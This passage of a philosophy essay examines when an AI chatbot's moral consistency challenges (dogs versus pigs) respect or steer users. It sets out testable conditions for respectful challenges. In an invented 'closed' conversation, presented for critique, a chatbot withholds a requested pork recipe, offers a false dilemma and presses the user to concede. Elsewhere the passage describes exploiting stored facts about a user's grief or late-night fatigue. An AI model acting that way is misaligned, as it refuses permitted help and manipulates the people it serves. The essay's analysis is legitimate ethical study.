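Tsai's first condition concerns distrust of people's ability to look after their own well-being. But the buyer's choice affects pigs, and Marius's mother was deciding whether a man would live, so someone could speak up for the pigs or the man without implying that the listener runs their own life badly. However, Galley follows the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in extending paternalism to other matters within a person's control, and he counts forming moral judgments as one of them. On this view, the friend may bring up the pigs' interests but must still leave the judgment about pork to the buyer.

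Galley does not think Tsai's three conditions are enough to make persuasion objectionable. Anyone who tries to persuade someone must think that person has missed something, so some distrust is unavoidable. Peter's mistake was to present so much evidence so early, with such certainty, and to refuse to let Claire change his mind. If he had mentioned one article she might have missed and listened to her answer, she would have had much less reason to complain.

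*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, agrees that persuasion can be disrespectful but for a different reason, which is that persuasion is wrong when it goes against the person's will. By that standard, an hour of hard questions may not wrong a buyer who enjoys having their opinions tested, but someone who has asked to eat in peace could object to a single gentle question.

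Tone matters too. Galley describes a persuader who expects the other person to understand the reasons but leaves them no room to argue back, and tells them to keep thinking until they agree. He thinks such a persuader demands respect without returning it. An AI that confidently answers every objection could give the same impression, even if it never says the discussion is closed.

### What changes when the questioner is an AI system

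Suppose that mentioning dogs first changes the conclusion of two people in every hundred. A friend who always does this would change the conclusion of one person among fifty acquaintances, but an AI with ten million users would change the conclusions of 200,000, all in the same direction. Friends have different habits, so their influences partly cancel out.

A fair question does not become unfair to one user because millions of others get it too, though this does raise the stakes. Scale can change the verdict because a company with millions of conversations, unlike the friend, can measure what the order does to people. If the company then keeps the order because it likes the result, it is doing what Jones did on the train.

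A system that questioned meat-eaters but never vegetarians could slant public opinion even if every conversation were fair. No selection of topics is neutral, since leaving a practice unquestioned also helps preserve it. Letting users pick the topics and publishing a list of those the system raises unprompted would at least make the selection visible.

Unequal stamina affects whether each conversation respects the buyer's agency or steers them. A friend tires about as fast as the buyer, while an AI system can produce its fiftieth comparison as quickly as its first. The encyclopedia reports a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Cholbi that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Someone who gives in after the fiftieth comparison may have learned little except that the system can keep producing them. The system's superior skill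 is less troubling if it also uses that skill to state the buyer's defence better than the buyer could, but using it for only one side would be steering.

Information about the user can make a challenge more accurate. A system that has stored what a user said about dogs in March can quote it and ask whether she still agrees. But it may also have stored that her dog has just died, or that she concedes points more easily late at night. Choosing a comparison because of her loss, or a time because she is more likely to concede, would exploit a vulnerability, as Susser and colleagues use the term. Whether a challenge based on personal information is manipulative therefore depends on how the system uses that information and whether the user can tell.

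The system may also have no convictions of its own at risk. Galley, borrowing from the philosopher Colin Marshall, thinks that respecting other people as reasoners includes being open to learning from them. A model can concede a point to one user and then put the same question, unchanged, to the next. This alone does not seem disrespectful. The questionnaire in the Spanish study had no convictions either, and that does not seem to have wronged anyone. A system would do wrong if it falsely claimed that it, too, was struggling with the question. But users lose a safeguard, because a friend who also eats bacon has to face the same question and is more likely to notice if it is unfair.

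Whether the user asked for the challenge matters more. Breakey thinks people should influence one another with their consent, or at least in ways they would be expected to consent to. Someone who asks for a pork recipe has consented to receiving help with cooking. Marius did not wait for an invitation, but he was a member of the family, the Germans might have killed him too, and Baalsrud's life depended on the answer. A recipe assistant has no comparable place in its user's life. So in ordinary cases, a challenge that would have been fine if the user had wanted it can be disrespectful if the user didn't ask for it. The system could instead offer to discuss the question, and drop it if the user ignores the offer.

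### Two conversations about dogs and pigs

In both invented conversations, a woman tells a chatbot that she has just read about dog farms and found them horrifying. She then asks for a pork chop recipe. The numbers mark where the conversations differ.

In the open version, the chatbot gives her the recipe, adds that some people wonder how these two views fit together, and asks whether she would like to discuss that (1). She says she would. The chatbot explains that it wants to help her test her views, not talk her out of pork. It says she might change her mind about pork, change her mind about dogs, find a difference that justifies both views, keep both without a reason, or leave the question open (2). It asks whether she sees a difference that matters. She says people bred dogs to be companions. "That could matter," the chatbot replies. "People often think they owe more to those who depend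 on them. Would you feel the same about a dog that a farmer had bred only for meat?" (3) She says it would still bother her, though perhaps a little less. The chatbot says this seems to count partly for her explanation and partly against it, and asks whether she wants to go on (4). She decides to think about it and starts cooking.

In the closed version, the chatbot does not give her the recipe. "Pigs suffer as much as dogs do," it says. "Why is it all right to do things to a pig that horrify you when people do them to a dog?" (1) She says she has never thought about it. "Then either pigs' suffering doesn't matter or pork is wrong," the chatbot says. "Which is it?" (2) She says that people bred dogs to be companions. "Nobody bred wolves to be companions. Would you torture a wolf?" (3) She says of course not. "So companionship isn't the reason, and you agree that buying pork is wrong." She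 supposes so. The chatbot praises her honesty and gives her a lentil recipe instead (4).

At the first point, one chatbot offers a discussion, while the other starts one and withholds what she asked for. At the second, the closed version gives her only two options, though she could also think that pigs' suffering matters but dogs have a special claim, or say that she does not know.

The question about wolves, at the third point, is fair because it shows that companionship is not the only thing that makes cruelty wrong. But in the closed version, the questioner treats it as showing that companionship makes no difference and that no other difference exists. In the open version, the questioner states what can be said for her answer before testing it. At the fourth point, the closed version ends as soon as she agrees, while in the open version she can stop without agreeing to anything.

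The closed version consists almost entirely of questions and reasons, and the woman uses her own judgment to answer, but it still narrows that judgment. The open version also influences her, since she might never have compared the animals otherwise, and it still relies on her horror at dog farms. She could decide that eating pork is wrong after the open conversation too, so someone who checked only people's final opinions could not tell which method had been used.

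### Conditions for a respectful challenge

The worries so far suggest five conditions an AI system should meet when it presses a consistency challenge. Testers could check them without first determining what the system intends.

| Condition | What it guards against | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Challenges that go against the user's will | Count the challenges that begin before a user has asked for one or accepted an offer |
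| Disclosed aim | Influence that works only while it stays hidden | Show users the system's instructions afterwards and ask if they would have answered differently |
| All exits named | False beliefs about what the options are | Ask independent readers which options each conversation left open |
| Freedom to stop | Concessions that come from fatigue or pressure | Have test users stop at various points, and check that the system ends the challenge and still helps them |
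| Equal readiness to accept either resolution | Questioning only the answers the system dislikes | Have matched test users settle on opposite answers, and compare the follow-up questions they get |

For example, if test users who defend eating pork get an average of four further questions and users who condemn it get none, the system fails the last condition. Testers should also run the test in the other direction, with a vegetarian defending a view that conflicts with one of their other commitments.

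Asking for consent will leave out many of the people who most need a challenge. Polus is unlikely to have volunteered to have his view of tyrants tested, and people who blame all Muslims for one attack may not want anyone to examine their double standard. Breakey allows that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, and the same could be true of challenging people without their consent. But if a user is about to hurt someone, a system should object openly rather than use questions to lead them to the objection.

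Disclosing the aim of a challenge may not protect people from being steered. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing, who notices more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Disclosure could also make people defensive, as Bruneau and colleagues suspected their confrontational videos did, and lead them to look for excuses. Some challenges would then persuade fewer people. But a challenge that works only on people who do not know its purpose fails Breakey's sunlight test and is hard to defend as respectful.

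Nobody can list every possible difference between dogs and pigs, but a system can name the general kinds of answer, as in the open conversation, and invite users to suggest differences it has not mentioned. Naming particular differences could steer users toward keeping both verdicts, because someone who would have faced the conflict honestly might seize on the first excuse the system supplies. Asking for users' own ideas before adding others should reduce this risk without hiding anything.

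Users who are free to stop may do so just when the questions become interesting. Euthyphro, for example, said he was in a hurry once he had run out of definitions. Still, they can think about the question later and come back to it. Users who feel unable to stop may say whatever will end the conversation, as Callicles did, and then their answers show neither them nor the system what they think.

The hardest condition to defend is that the challenger must be equally ready to accept either resolution. The buyer can become consistent by ceasing to care about dogs, and a person who blames all Muslims for one attack can become consistent by blaming all white people for another. A system that accepted these results as readily as the alternatives would seem indifferent to cruelty and prejudice. A challenger can also respect people while preferring one outcome, as Galley's persuaders can treat people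 as capable reasoners while wanting to change their minds.

One answer is to require equal scrutiny instead of equal approval. The system would test each resolution equally hard, so a buyer who decided to condemn pork would also have to consider what that implied about chicken, leather and medical research. If users asked for the system's view, it could give it with reasons. It could also argue openly against plainly cruel views instead of asking Socratic questions. In practice, the developer would decide which views are plainly cruel, so equal scrutiny limits the developer's influence over users but cannot remove it.

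Marius would not meet most of these conditions. He did not ask whether his mother wanted to examine her views, he named no exits, and he would hardly have been content if she had answered that the family in Oslo should surrender her son. Yet few people would say he steered her. She had known him all his life, she could see what he wanted and why, and she could argue back for as long as she liked. The conditions are meant for a questioner that users know much less well and that never gets tired, and families can often do without them.
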